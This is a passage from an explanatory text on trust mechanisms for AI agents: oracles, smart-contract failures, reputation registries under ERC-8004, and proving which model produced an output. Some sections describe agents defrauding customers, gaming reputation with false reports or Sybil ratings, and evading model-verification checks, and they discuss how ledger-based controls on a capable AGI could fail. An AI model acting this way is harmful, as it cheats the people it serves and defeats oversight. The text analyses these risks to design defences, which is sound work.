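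Where an oracle is necessary, the agents have to choose one carefully. The user's agent could withhold confirmation of delivery to collect the agency's deposit, and the agency's agent could confirm delivery without buying anything to claim the money. The airline knows whether it issued the ticket and has little to gain from this booking. However, an agency that has bought nothing would profit from bribing the oracle with any amount below 260 euros, and an oracle that serves a thousand such contracts controls 260,000 euros, so it would make sense for the oracle to put up a deposit too.

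The agents could also rely on several reporters. In an economic model by Cong and He (2018), *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, *K* reporters with equal weight state whether a delivery took place, and the ledger records a result at random in proportion to their reports. One liar among 20 therefore changes the result with a probability of 1/20. If a reporter gains *b* from a wrong result, and lying costs it *h*, for example in lost reputation, then lying pays only if

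*b*/*K* > *h*

If a wrong result is worth 200 euros to each reporter and lying costs 10, it takes at least 20 reporters to make lying unprofitable. This supports decentralisation, but in the model's basic version every reporter observes the delivery perfectly and decides independently. In the flight case, all 20 would probably check the airline's booking system, so a false entry there would mislead them all. One party might also control several reporters. Adding reporters mainly helps when they can find out what happened separately.

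### The DAO and Terra

Even with an honest oracle, a smart contract can fail because its code does something its authors did not intend or because they based it on false assumptions about the world.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, after its launch in April 2016. On 17 June an attacker began to drain it, using a bug that worked like this in simplified form:

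1. The attacker's program asks to withdraw its balance of 100 ether.
2. The fund's program checks that the balance is 100 and sends the money.
3. The arrival of the money triggers the attacker's program, which immediately asks for 100 ether again.
4. The fund's program has not yet reduced the balance, so it sends another 100, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million at the time. Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented the theft, and trying to prove mathematically that withdrawals never exceed balances would have revealed the mistake.

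In July 2016 most of Ethereum's participants switched to modified software that moved the money into a new contract, from which the investors could recover it. Those who rejected the change kept running the old chain, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the gains. A rule change that splits a chain in two is called a fork.

A blockchain protects entries and balances against any small group, but not against most of its participants acting together. The DAO's investors recovered their money because most participants agreed to change their software. An agency that loses a 60-euro deposit through a similar bug is unlikely to persuade thousands of strangers to do the same. It needs a contract that allows for correction, such as a delay before large payments or an arbitrator who can reverse them, though it would have to trust the arbitrator.

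The Terra blockchain failed without a bug in its software. Its digital coin, UST, was meant to stay at one dollar. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, Terra's other coin. If UST fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for LUNA worth a dollar and make a two-cent profit. Such trades removed UST from circulation and pushed its price back up.

This works only while people want to buy LUNA. At a LUNA price of $80, redeeming a billion UST creates 12.5 million new LUNA. At 10 cents, it creates 10 billion, which lowers the price further. In May 2022 holders lost confidence in both coins, and the resulting spiral wiped out about $45 billion of market value in under a week, even though the programs ran as written.

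The DAO's fault was in the kernel, the part that experts could have inspected and tested. Terra's was in the context, because no check of the code could show that LUNA would keep finding buyers. The flight contract could fail in either way. A bug might let the agency withdraw its deposit twice. Or the code might work perfectly but be based on the assumption that an issued ticket gets the user to Vienna. It would then pay the agency when the airline issues the ticket, even if the airline cancels the flight the next day. Formal proofs help with the bug, but someone has to anticipate the cancellation and write it into the terms.

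### Exploiting the order of transactions

An order that everyone agrees on can still be unfair. On most public blockchains, one participant at a time, the block producer, assembles the next batch of entries, called a block. The block producer sees waiting transactions before they take effect and chooses their order. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations in the Ethereum ecosystem, argue that this lets block producers exploit other agents' commitments. A block producer can simulate what a waiting transaction will do, then insert its own transaction just before or after it. The profit from such tactics is known as maximal extractable value, or MEV.

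Suppose a smart contract trades travel vouchers for euros. It holds 10,000 of each and sets its price so that the two amounts, multiplied together, always make 100 million. The user's agent submits an order to spend 1,000 euros. On its own, this would raise the euros to 11,000 and leave 9,091 vouchers, so the user would get 909. A block producer can step in:

1. It places its own order for 1,000 euros first and gets the 909 vouchers.
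2. The user's order now runs at a worse price and gets only 758 vouchers.
3. The producer sells its 909 vouchers back to the contract for 1,180 euros.

Ignoring fees, the producer gains 180 euros and the user ends up with 151 fewer vouchers. Every signature is valid and the contract has followed its rules.

The user's agent could limit the damage by making its order conditional on receiving at least 880 vouchers. It could also send a cryptographic commitment to the order and reveal the order only after its place in the sequence is fixed, though this requires an extra round of messages and, as with sealed bids, a deposit.

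Sun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever agents coordinate through a mediator, not only on blockchains. Their example is two cars that meet at a crossing. A mediator draws a random signal that tells each car whether to go fast, be cautious or stop. If both cars obey, each earns about 4.3 points on average, but a car that always gets to go fast while the other stops earns 7. Its owner could pay the mediator more than two points per crossing for that and still profit. The other car cannot prove cheating from a single crossing, because an honest draw could have given the same signal. The cars could avoid a mediator by using commitments to draw the signal jointly, as in a coin flip by message, but they would then need a way to handle a car that refuses to open its commitment.

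### How shared ledgers can help sellers collude

In Cong and He's model, information on a shared ledger can both help and harm customers. Two established sellers always deliver, while a newcomer may be honest or fraudulent. Without a blockchain, customers cannot make payment depend on delivery, so they avoid the newcomer. With a blockchain, an honest newcomer can offer to be paid only if it delivers, and a fraudulent newcomer gains nothing by making the same offer. More honest sellers therefore enter, and prices fall.

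The harm arises because the sellers may help keep the ledger. Suppose two airlines have tacitly agreed on a high fare. In half of the weeks, customers appear and each airline earns 50 euros, and in the other half nobody travels. An airline that secretly undercuts the fare takes all the customers and earns an extra 50 euros that week, but loses the gains from future cooperation. Let δ be today's value of a euro earned next week.

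**Without a shared ledger**, an airline with no customers cannot tell whether demand is low or its rival has cheated. To deter cheating, both must start a price war whenever either has an empty week, even if the cause was low demand. If the war is permanent and eliminates profits, the agreement is worth *V* = ½(50 + δ*V*), so *V* = 25/(1 − ½δ). Cheating does not pay if δ*V* ≥ 50, which requires δ ≥ 1. No airline that prefers money sooner meets this condition, and shorter price wars do not change the result.

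With a shared ledger, both airlines see whether any customers bought tickets that week, so they start a price war only if one of them has cheated. Now *V* = 25/(1 − δ), and cheating does not pay if δ ≥ 2/3. Almost any business meets that condition when profits are weekly.

Encrypting the entries may not prevent this. Cong and He point out that a record keeper learns of a sale just by being asked to verify it. They suggest separating those who keep the ledger from those who trade on it, although the sellers may be the people best able to judge whether a delivery took place. Regulators could also join as record keepers and look for collusion.

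Sellers could go further and write a cartel into a smart contract that automatically fines any member that takes a customer out of turn. Cong and He expect such open agreements to be easy to detect. Schrepel's *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019) classifies the different forms of blockchain collusion for lawyers. The economic result is theoretical, and customers in the model can end up better or worse off. Still, the result suggests that airlines' agents should not confirm each other's sales.

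### Carlson's eleven axioms

The most ambitious use of these tools is a plan to secure artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, went through published lists of ways in which AI could become dangerous and asked what would block each one. The result was eleven "axioms", most of which rely on distributed ledgers, the broader family of shared records to which blockchains belong:

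| Purpose | Axioms, with Carlson's numbers |
|---|---|
| Control access | Licences for AGI technology, traded on a market (1); verified identities (7); denial of resources to errant systems through petitions on a ledger (11) |
| Set values | Ethics stored on a ledger so that nobody can alter or delete them (2); morality, defined as no use of force or fraud, stored the same way (3); a control structure with these values at its roots (4) |
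| Track components | Unique codes for hardware and software (5); components that check their own configuration (6); an audit trail of their use (10) |
| Enforce rules | Smart contracts (8); software modules on a decentralised network that no single party controls (9) |

Carlson describes the set as necessary and sufficient to prevent harm in most known scenarios and to align AGI's values with human values. The argument for automation is that AI systems may one day improve themselves too fast for people to step in. Each generation would then release key technology to the next only if a smart contract confirmed that the successor met agreed conditions.

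The paper is more cautious than this summary claim may suggest. Carlson uses "ensuring" safety to mean lowering the probability of danger as far as possible, and he offers no formal proof. The axioms alone do not seem to solve the case of a single AI system that overpowers all others, and the ban on fraud does not cover a system that can persuade people of almost anything. The published reviews give little reason for more confidence, because both referees asked only for minor changes, mostly to the presentation, and neither questioned whether the axioms were sufficient.

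Storing ethical rules unalterably does not by itself make a system follow them. Two AI booking agents could have the same permanent ledger entry, "do not defraud customers", even though one developer trained its agent to comply and the other trained its agent to earn as much commission as possible. The entry could not be what makes the first agent honest, because the second has the same one. An entry affects behaviour only if the agent reads it, interprets it as intended and gives it priority over other goals.

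Carlson assigns this work to axiom 4, the control structure, and suggests a behaviour tree, a program that selects actions by working down from general rules to particular ones. Carlson acknowledges that aligning such a structure with human values may take significant development. That alignment is most of the problem of making AI safe, and a ledger does not help solve it. The task is harder for language models, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training and they have no equivalent of the tree's root where a rule could be attached. Developers could put a hash of those numbers on a ledger so that others could detect changes to the model, but the hash would not show whether the original was honest.

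Defining morality as the absence of force and fraud also raises the oracle problem. A smart contract can check that both parties signed a sale, but not whether one of them lied to get the signature. Someone has to report the fraud to the contract, and a very capable AI system might deceive whoever reports it.

Carlson proposes having many AGIs instead of a single dominant one. If 500 AGIs had to agree before the next generation could use new technology, one faulty system would be unlikely to get its decision approved. Under the one-third bound, the group could tolerate 166 faulty members. However, the plan relies on systems failing independently, and systems that inherit their values from the same predecessor may share its faults. A smart contract can withhold a stored algorithm, but it cannot stop an AI system from rediscovering it. Carlson notes that people often repeat discoveries, and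 gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented within about ten years of each other.

The axioms about access and tracking are more promising. A smart contract could release payments for computing time only to systems with a current licence, and an audit trail could show which component someone used without permission. These measures do not depend on the AI system's cooperation, provided it has no other way to get what it needs. They could limit the damage from a badly aligned system, but they are not enough to ensure safety. They also do not require a blockchain if the data centres, licensing bodies and regulators involved accept a common operator and a witnessed log.

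## Public reputation records for agents

Carlson's plan to deny resources to errant AI systems requires a record of which systems have misbehaved. Ordinary buyers need a similar record. A smart contract can hold a user's 200 euros until a ticket arrives, but it does not help the user's agent choose between two unfamiliar booking agents. People making such a choice usually look at ratings from earlier customers. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, gives agents a public place to find each other and to leave and read such ratings.

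### Three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries, each of them a smart contract. The blockchain holds short entries, while longer documents usually stay elsewhere:

| Registry | On the blockchain | Usually outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner, a link to its registration file and an address for payments | The registration file, with the agent's name, description and services |
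| Reputation | The rating, up to two tags such as "uptime", the reviewer's address and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the rating | An optional file with details, such as the task and a proof of payment |
| Validation | Who checked the agent's work, a hash of the request and a result from 0 to 100 | The data needed to repeat the check, and the evidence |

For a booking agent, the path from registration to rating looks like this:

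1. *Register.* The agency calls the identity registry, which gives the agent a number and records the agency as its owner.
2. *Describe.* The agency publishes a registration file that lists the agent's services, for example the address of its Agent Card, and stores the link in the registry.
3. *Choose.* The user's agent reads the file and asks the reputation registry for the average of earlier ratings.
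4. *Buy.* The two agents agree on a ticket and the user pays. ERC-8004 does not cover this step.
5. *Rate.* The user's agent sends the reputation registry a number, such as 90, with the tag "quality". It can add a link to a file with details, and the file's hash.

A reviewer can withdraw a rating, which marks the entry but does not delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, so the agency could show that it has since paid a refund.

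A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and let customers rate an agent only if it had signed an authorisation for them, normally on accepting the task. The version in use has neither rule. The signature requirement would have kept strangers from giving an agent bad ratings, though an agent could still have authorised its own fake customers.

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The validation registry is meant to hold stronger evidence than customers' opinions, such as a second party's rerun of the job or an attestation of the program that did it. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while a working group finished the attestation part. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), revised in autumn 2026, still reports no working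 version on the three blockchains it examined. So in practice, a buyer who consults ERC-8004 about an unfamiliar agent has only the ratings.

### What the registrations contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every event that the two live registries had recorded on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, up to 13 May 2026. They downloaded the files behind the links, worked out the fee for each transaction and looked for payments to the agents through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other small sums over the web. The data cover 173,473 registered agents:

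| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most registrations are therefore placeholders, and even a declared service may not work. One template, describing an AI trading agent, accounts for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

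Other counts also show that registrations are a poor measure of use. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered there, all in under eight hours. Liu could retrieve and read a registration file for only 72 of them. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains as of 3 August. BSC had 62% of the agents but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the agents and 79% of the ratings.

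The totals conflict, however. Jin and colleagues report 11,705 ratings on BSC in August, fewer than half the number Xiong and colleagues found in May, even though the registry never deletes a rating. They also report fewer agents on Ethereum and Base. The earlier figures are probably more reliable, because Xiong and colleagues read the events themselves, whereas Jin and colleagues took totals from a public statistics service.

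### How one rating can ruin an average

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few false ones must not be able to move the average far, each must come from a real transaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than it can earn. The ratings on all three chains meet none of these conditions.

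Ratings are not all on the same scale, because the contract accepts almost any number with any tag so that reviewers can record things like response times or revenue. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenues. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. Of 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, half were 4 or less and a quarter were 86 or more, presumably because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100.

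**Resistance to false ratings.** Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so that they add up to *nm*. An attacker who wants the mean to be *t* adds one rating *v* such that

(*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1) = *t*

which gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If a booking agent has nine ratings with a mean of 90, a rival that wants to lower the mean to 50 needs to submit a rating of 10 × 50 − 9 × 90 = −310. This reduces the sum from 810 to 500, which gives a mean of 50 over ten ratings. The same formula gives the rating needed to raise a mean.

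A long record hardly protects an agent's mean rating from a single extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. The contract accepts ratings as low as −10³⁸ and as high as 10³⁸.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 makes this harder. The rival would need eight ratings of zero, instead of one of −310, to get the booking agent below 50. It would need 1,549 zeros for the agent with 1,552 ratings, but these would cost about four dollars in total at the typical fee on Base. Raising a mean is often even easier, because most agents have few ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each chain needed one extra rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90.

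**Real transactions.** On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so a reader cannot tell whether their ratings are false.

The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, the median agent with any traceable income had received 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating. This comparison is limited because an attacker cannot take money that an agent has already earned. It shows that manipulation was cheap, but there was not yet much to gain from it.

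### Many reviewers with the same source of money

The reputation registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but blockchain addresses are free to create, so the owner can send a few cents to a new address and rate the agent from there. Addresses that one party controls but presents as independent reviewers are called Sybil identities.

Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing who had funded each reviewer's address. A new address normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it its first coins. The researchers identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's own first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same address, whether on one chain or several. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC (45 of 76 addresses) and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings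 would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base with no ratings.

Addresses with the same first funder may have different owners, since two strangers can withdraw coins from the same exchange. A trail with several steps is more likely to end at an exchange. The study excludes smart contracts as funders, but it does not mention excluding exchanges' wallets, and it gives no error rate. The percentages may therefore include many independent reviewers. The method can also miss attackers, such as those who fund each address from a different exchange.

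The behaviour of the largest groups is better evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 addresses with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. The operator had funded the addresses through a smart contract, so the flagging method probably missed this group.

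Coordinated ratings are not always fraudulent, though. Liu found that one address had written 65.8% of the ratings of the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, and considers that address an automated monitor that checks whether agents respond. A monitoring company that used twenty addresses would look like a Sybil attack. The flagged ratings also did not always inflate scores. Removing them lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BSC, counting only agents that had other ratings.

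Neither Liu nor Jin and colleagues tested the Sybil percentages, so they come from a single study. Even if the percentages are far from correct, the 29,444 ratings on BSC came from 76 addresses, so a buyer would be wrong to read them as the views of thousands of customers.

### Choosing whose ratings to count

The raw average in ERC-8004 was not meant to be a signal of trust. ERC-8004 warns that the average is open to Sybil attacks unless the reader filters by reviewer, and the deployed contract computes an average only for a list of reviewers that the reader supplies. Other services are expected to rate the reviewers and compute better scores. If a reader filters by reviewer, the rating of −310 does no harm, because ratings from reviewers not on the reader's list do not count.

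Xiong and colleagues reply that the services for rating reviewers do not exist yet. Filtering by tag does not help while tags have no fixed scale, and any outside service has to work with the same unproven ratings. The designers' advice works for an agency with five long-standing partners, because it can count only those partners' ratings. A newcomer without partners first has to find out which reviewers to trust, which is much the same problem as deciding which sellers to trust.

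Agents can also exploit a system that rates reviewers. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies agents that report others' misconduct and gain or lose standing depending on whether their reports prove true. If true and false reports count equally, an agent that files one true report for every two false ones can keep a positive reputation forever. If a false report counts three times as much as a true one, an agent that lies half the time settles at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposed fix penalizes each further false report more than the last, so the standing of an agent that keeps lying never levels off. The same rule would presumably lower the standing of an honest reviewer who makes occasional mistakes, and someone still has to find out which reports are true.

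Another approach uses payments instead of opinions. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by how well payments connect it to sellers that the buyer already trusts. If the user's agent has often paid a hotel service, and other customers of that service have also paid a booking agent, the booking agent gets a good rating. An attacker can invent a thousand customers who pay its own agent, but they affect the rating only if they also pay real money to sellers in the user's network.

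Ramji and colleagues at the digital-money company Circle used 66 million payments from 16 blockchains to simulate attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating these ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar customers have bought. But the payments in the data averaged only nine cents, so 20% of a small buyer's spending may be very little. A buyer who has never paid anyone also has no trusted sellers to start from.

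### A good record followed by a theft

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard itself:

| Recommendation | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| A fixed range for each tag, and medians or trimmed means instead of plain means | One extreme rating that decides the result |
| A proof of payment or of a completed task with each rating | Free ratings from people who were never customers |
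| A limit on the influence of each funder or principal | One party that counts as many |
| A deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them, or more weight for those who have paid more | Ratings that cost much less than the damage they do |

The proof of payment needs careful design. On Base, 770 ratings claimed to have one, but the registry does not check such claims, and the researchers flagged 92.6% of these ratings, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues want the registry to confirm that the money went to the rated agent's registered wallet. The researchers could trace the payments cited in 669 of the ratings, and in 668 cases the money had gone to an escrow contract that many agents share. The proposed check would reject those 668 ratings, including any honest ones, but it would accept ratings from an agency that paid its own agent through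 a second wallet and so got the money back, minus fees.

None of the four changes stops a patient attacker. Suppose a booking agent sells 500 tickets honestly and earns a mean rating of 95, then takes money from 20 customers and delivers nothing. The 500 good ratings are real, come from independent people and are backed by payments. The deposit in the last row doesn't help because it belongs to the reviewers. If all 20 cheated customers give a rating of zero, the mean only falls to 91. A median would barely move, because a few low ratings have little effect on it, whether they are false or true. Giving recent ratings more weight would warn later customers sooner, but the first 20 would still lose their money.

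*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between staying honest and stealing. A good reputation brings future business, which is a reason to stay honest, but it also brings in more money that the agent could steal. Suppose a booking agent handles 10,000 euros a week, earns 500 from it honestly and could steal 8,000. If it steals, it has to start again under a new identity, which costs 500 euros to set up, and it loses ten weeks of earnings, worth 5,000 euros. After subtracting these losses and the 500 euros it would have earned honestly that week, the agent is still 2,000 euros better off stealing. A deposit of more than 2,000 euros, which the agent itself forfeits if it cheats, would remove the temptation. If the agent could rebuild its reputation in two weeks, the deposit would have to exceed 6,000 euros.

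Under ERC-8004, someone who ruins one record may be able to recover quickly by buying another, because an identity is a token that its owner can sell along with its ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, would make new identities less useful by halving the score of an agent with one rating and giving full weight only to scores based on at least 1,024 ratings. This would also hold back honest newcomers and make long records more valuable to buy.

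Deposits have drawbacks too. A fixed deposit soon becomes too small for an agent whose business is growing, so Gatta and colleagues make it proportional to the business handled. But locking up money makes honest work less profitable, and in their model this can also reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its service. A smart contract that holds the deposit also needs an oracle to report whether the agent cheated.

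A buyer that decides in advance how much to risk can limit its losses without predicting who will cheat. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent may put any amount at risk if it bases a decision to pay directly on a public score. Instead, it proposes limiting payments by the amount of trust that agents have extended to one another. An attacker's new identities then share the trust that honest agents have given it, without adding to it. If honest agents have together trusted an attacker with 300 euros, it can take at most that much from them, however many identities it uses.

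## Proving which program produced a message

An agent can switch to a cheaper model and keep its key and ratings, so its customers cannot tell from a signature which model wrote a message. An airline that rents a model from a hosting company can have the same problem, because it cannot see what the company runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy in how they called tools.

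To show which program produced a message, another party can run the model again, the sender can attach a mathematical proof, or the sender's chip can sign a report on the program it loaded. ERC-8004's validation registry is intended for the results of such checks.

### Running the model again

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software either picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring high scores. If the airline's agent uses an open model, anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers set during training), run it on the same input and compare its answer with the agent's.

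The answers often differ even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips round much more finely, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

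Most of these differences have no effect. But if "economy" and "premium" have almost equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order. The model bases each token on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large model on one input gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the top-scoring token.

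*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two runs gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions and number format, and split the model across chips in the same way. This suits a company that checks its own servers, but strangers rarely have the same equipment. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that even if two implementations each give the same result every time, their results can still differ from each other.

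Karvonen and colleagues therefore allow for small differences:

1. *Agree on the randomness.* The airline's agent and the checker use the same seed, a number from which both compute the same "random" values.
2. *Write.* At each position, the agent's software adds these values to the scores and takes the token with the highest sum.
3. *Replay.* The checker feeds the prompt and the finished message into its own copy of the model. Models often read text three to five times faster than they write it, because they can process many tokens at once.
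4. *Measure the gaps.* At each position, the checker subtracts the sum for the agent's token from the highest sum it finds itself.
5. *Compare with honest runs.* It reduces any extreme gap to a fixed maximum, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand from honest runs on several types of chip.

The gap in step 4 is

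δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + *T*gᵢ) − (ℓₐ + *T*gₐ)

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, gᵢ the random value, *a* the token that the agent wrote, and *T* a setting for the amount of randomness. If the checker gets 7.31 for "economy" and 7.30 for "premium", and the agent wrote "premium", the gap of 0.01 may well be rounding. A gap of 3 would be hard to explain that way.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. They measured how well the method separated honest from altered setups at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save money, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Milder compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect in the two smaller models. In the largest model, with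 honest runs from different chips, the basic method failed to detect a slight increase in randomness, but a version that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it.

Because a flight quote may be only 30 tokens long, the method can show that an airline routinely uses a compressed model, but probably not that it used one for a particular quote. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a checker who examines 500 honest batches will also wrongly flag about five. Testing fresh messages clears airlines that were flagged by chance, but not an honest airline that was flagged because it uses an unusual chip. One honest implementation in the study differed from the others about as much as a compressed setup did, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Setting a tolerance therefore involves deciding what counts as the same model.

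Comparing the model's internal values instead of its words is faster. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression this way. But they warn that matching values show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. For example, an airline employee could type "no economy seats left", run the right model over the sentence and submit matching values.

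Checkers do not have to rerun everything. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in the model and lets a result stand unless someone disputes it. Allen and colleagues write that in such disputes, both sides usually commit to their intermediate results and compare the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, 20 comparisons isolate a single step, and the referee has to check only that one.

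All these methods require someone other than the sender to have the weights and the full input, and Karvonen and colleagues' word-based method also requires the seed. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have the weights. An airline may also refuse to show outsiders the instructions it gives its agent, which are part of the input.

### Proving a run without revealing the model

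With a zero-knowledge proof, the airline can keep both the weights and the instructions secret:

1. *Register.* The model's provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, once for each version.
2. *Run.* It runs the model on the user's request and sends the answer.
3. *Prove.* It computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to this input according to the model's rules, give this answer.
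4. *Check.* The user's agent checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer. If the input includes secret instructions, the provider commits to those as well, and the proof covers them.

A model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so the check has to be much shorter than the run. Most of the multiplications come from multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check such a product in the 1970s. Suppose the provider claims that *AB* = *C*, where *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random column of numbers *r*, say (1, 3), and multiplies both sides by it:

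- *Br* = (23, 31), so *A*(*Br*) = (85, 193).
- *Cr* = (85, 193), which agrees.

If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would have been (85, 196). For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, repeating the product takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. Proof systems compute with remainders after division by a prime *p*, and a wrong product then passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. Many use a related check called sumcheck, which also works when the checker has only commitments to the matrices.

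These systems work with whole numbers, so developers first have to convert the model, and the converted model behaves a little differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, gave the same top-ranked next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. The proof applies to the converted model, so the provider has to serve that version, and customers have to accept it in place of the original.

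### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

In 2023 Sun and colleagues put the overhead at 10 to 20 times the running time on an ordinary processor, for models about the size of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Other figures are far higher. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's announcement of a talk in May, puts the overhead that had held the field back at more than 1,000 times.

Progress since then has been fast. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, presented a proof system for GPT-style models in 2025. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, report that another system, zkPyTorch, needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights. For the far larger DeepSeek-V3, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) timed only some components. In 2026 Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, proved parts of a run of a 70-billion-weight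 model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 401 billion weights:

| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | A run of GPT-2 | 22 seconds on a CPU |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds |
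| Lim and Yong (September 2026) | 70 billion | 5 of the run's 163 parts | 21 minutes, in a process of about 13.9 hours |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32.5 billion | A text of 4,096 tokens, including every token of the reply | 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One token after each of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds for all 24, on one graphics chip |

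The two November systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and a shortened reply still passes. If the model wrote "Free cancellation until Thursday, then 80 euros", the airline could cut the message off after "Thursday" and still prove the shortened version. Solberg's proof prevents this by also covering where the reply ends. But Sable suits open models, because it does not hide the weights and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Both systems rely on hash functions, so the current doubts about elliptic curves do not affect their proofs.

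Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg's proofs of the 32.5-billion-weight model take 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number version, or about 90 times as long as a faster ordinary setup. Still, Solberg estimates that a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable when a 200-euro ticket depends on it. The agent can answer at once and send the proof a few minutes later.

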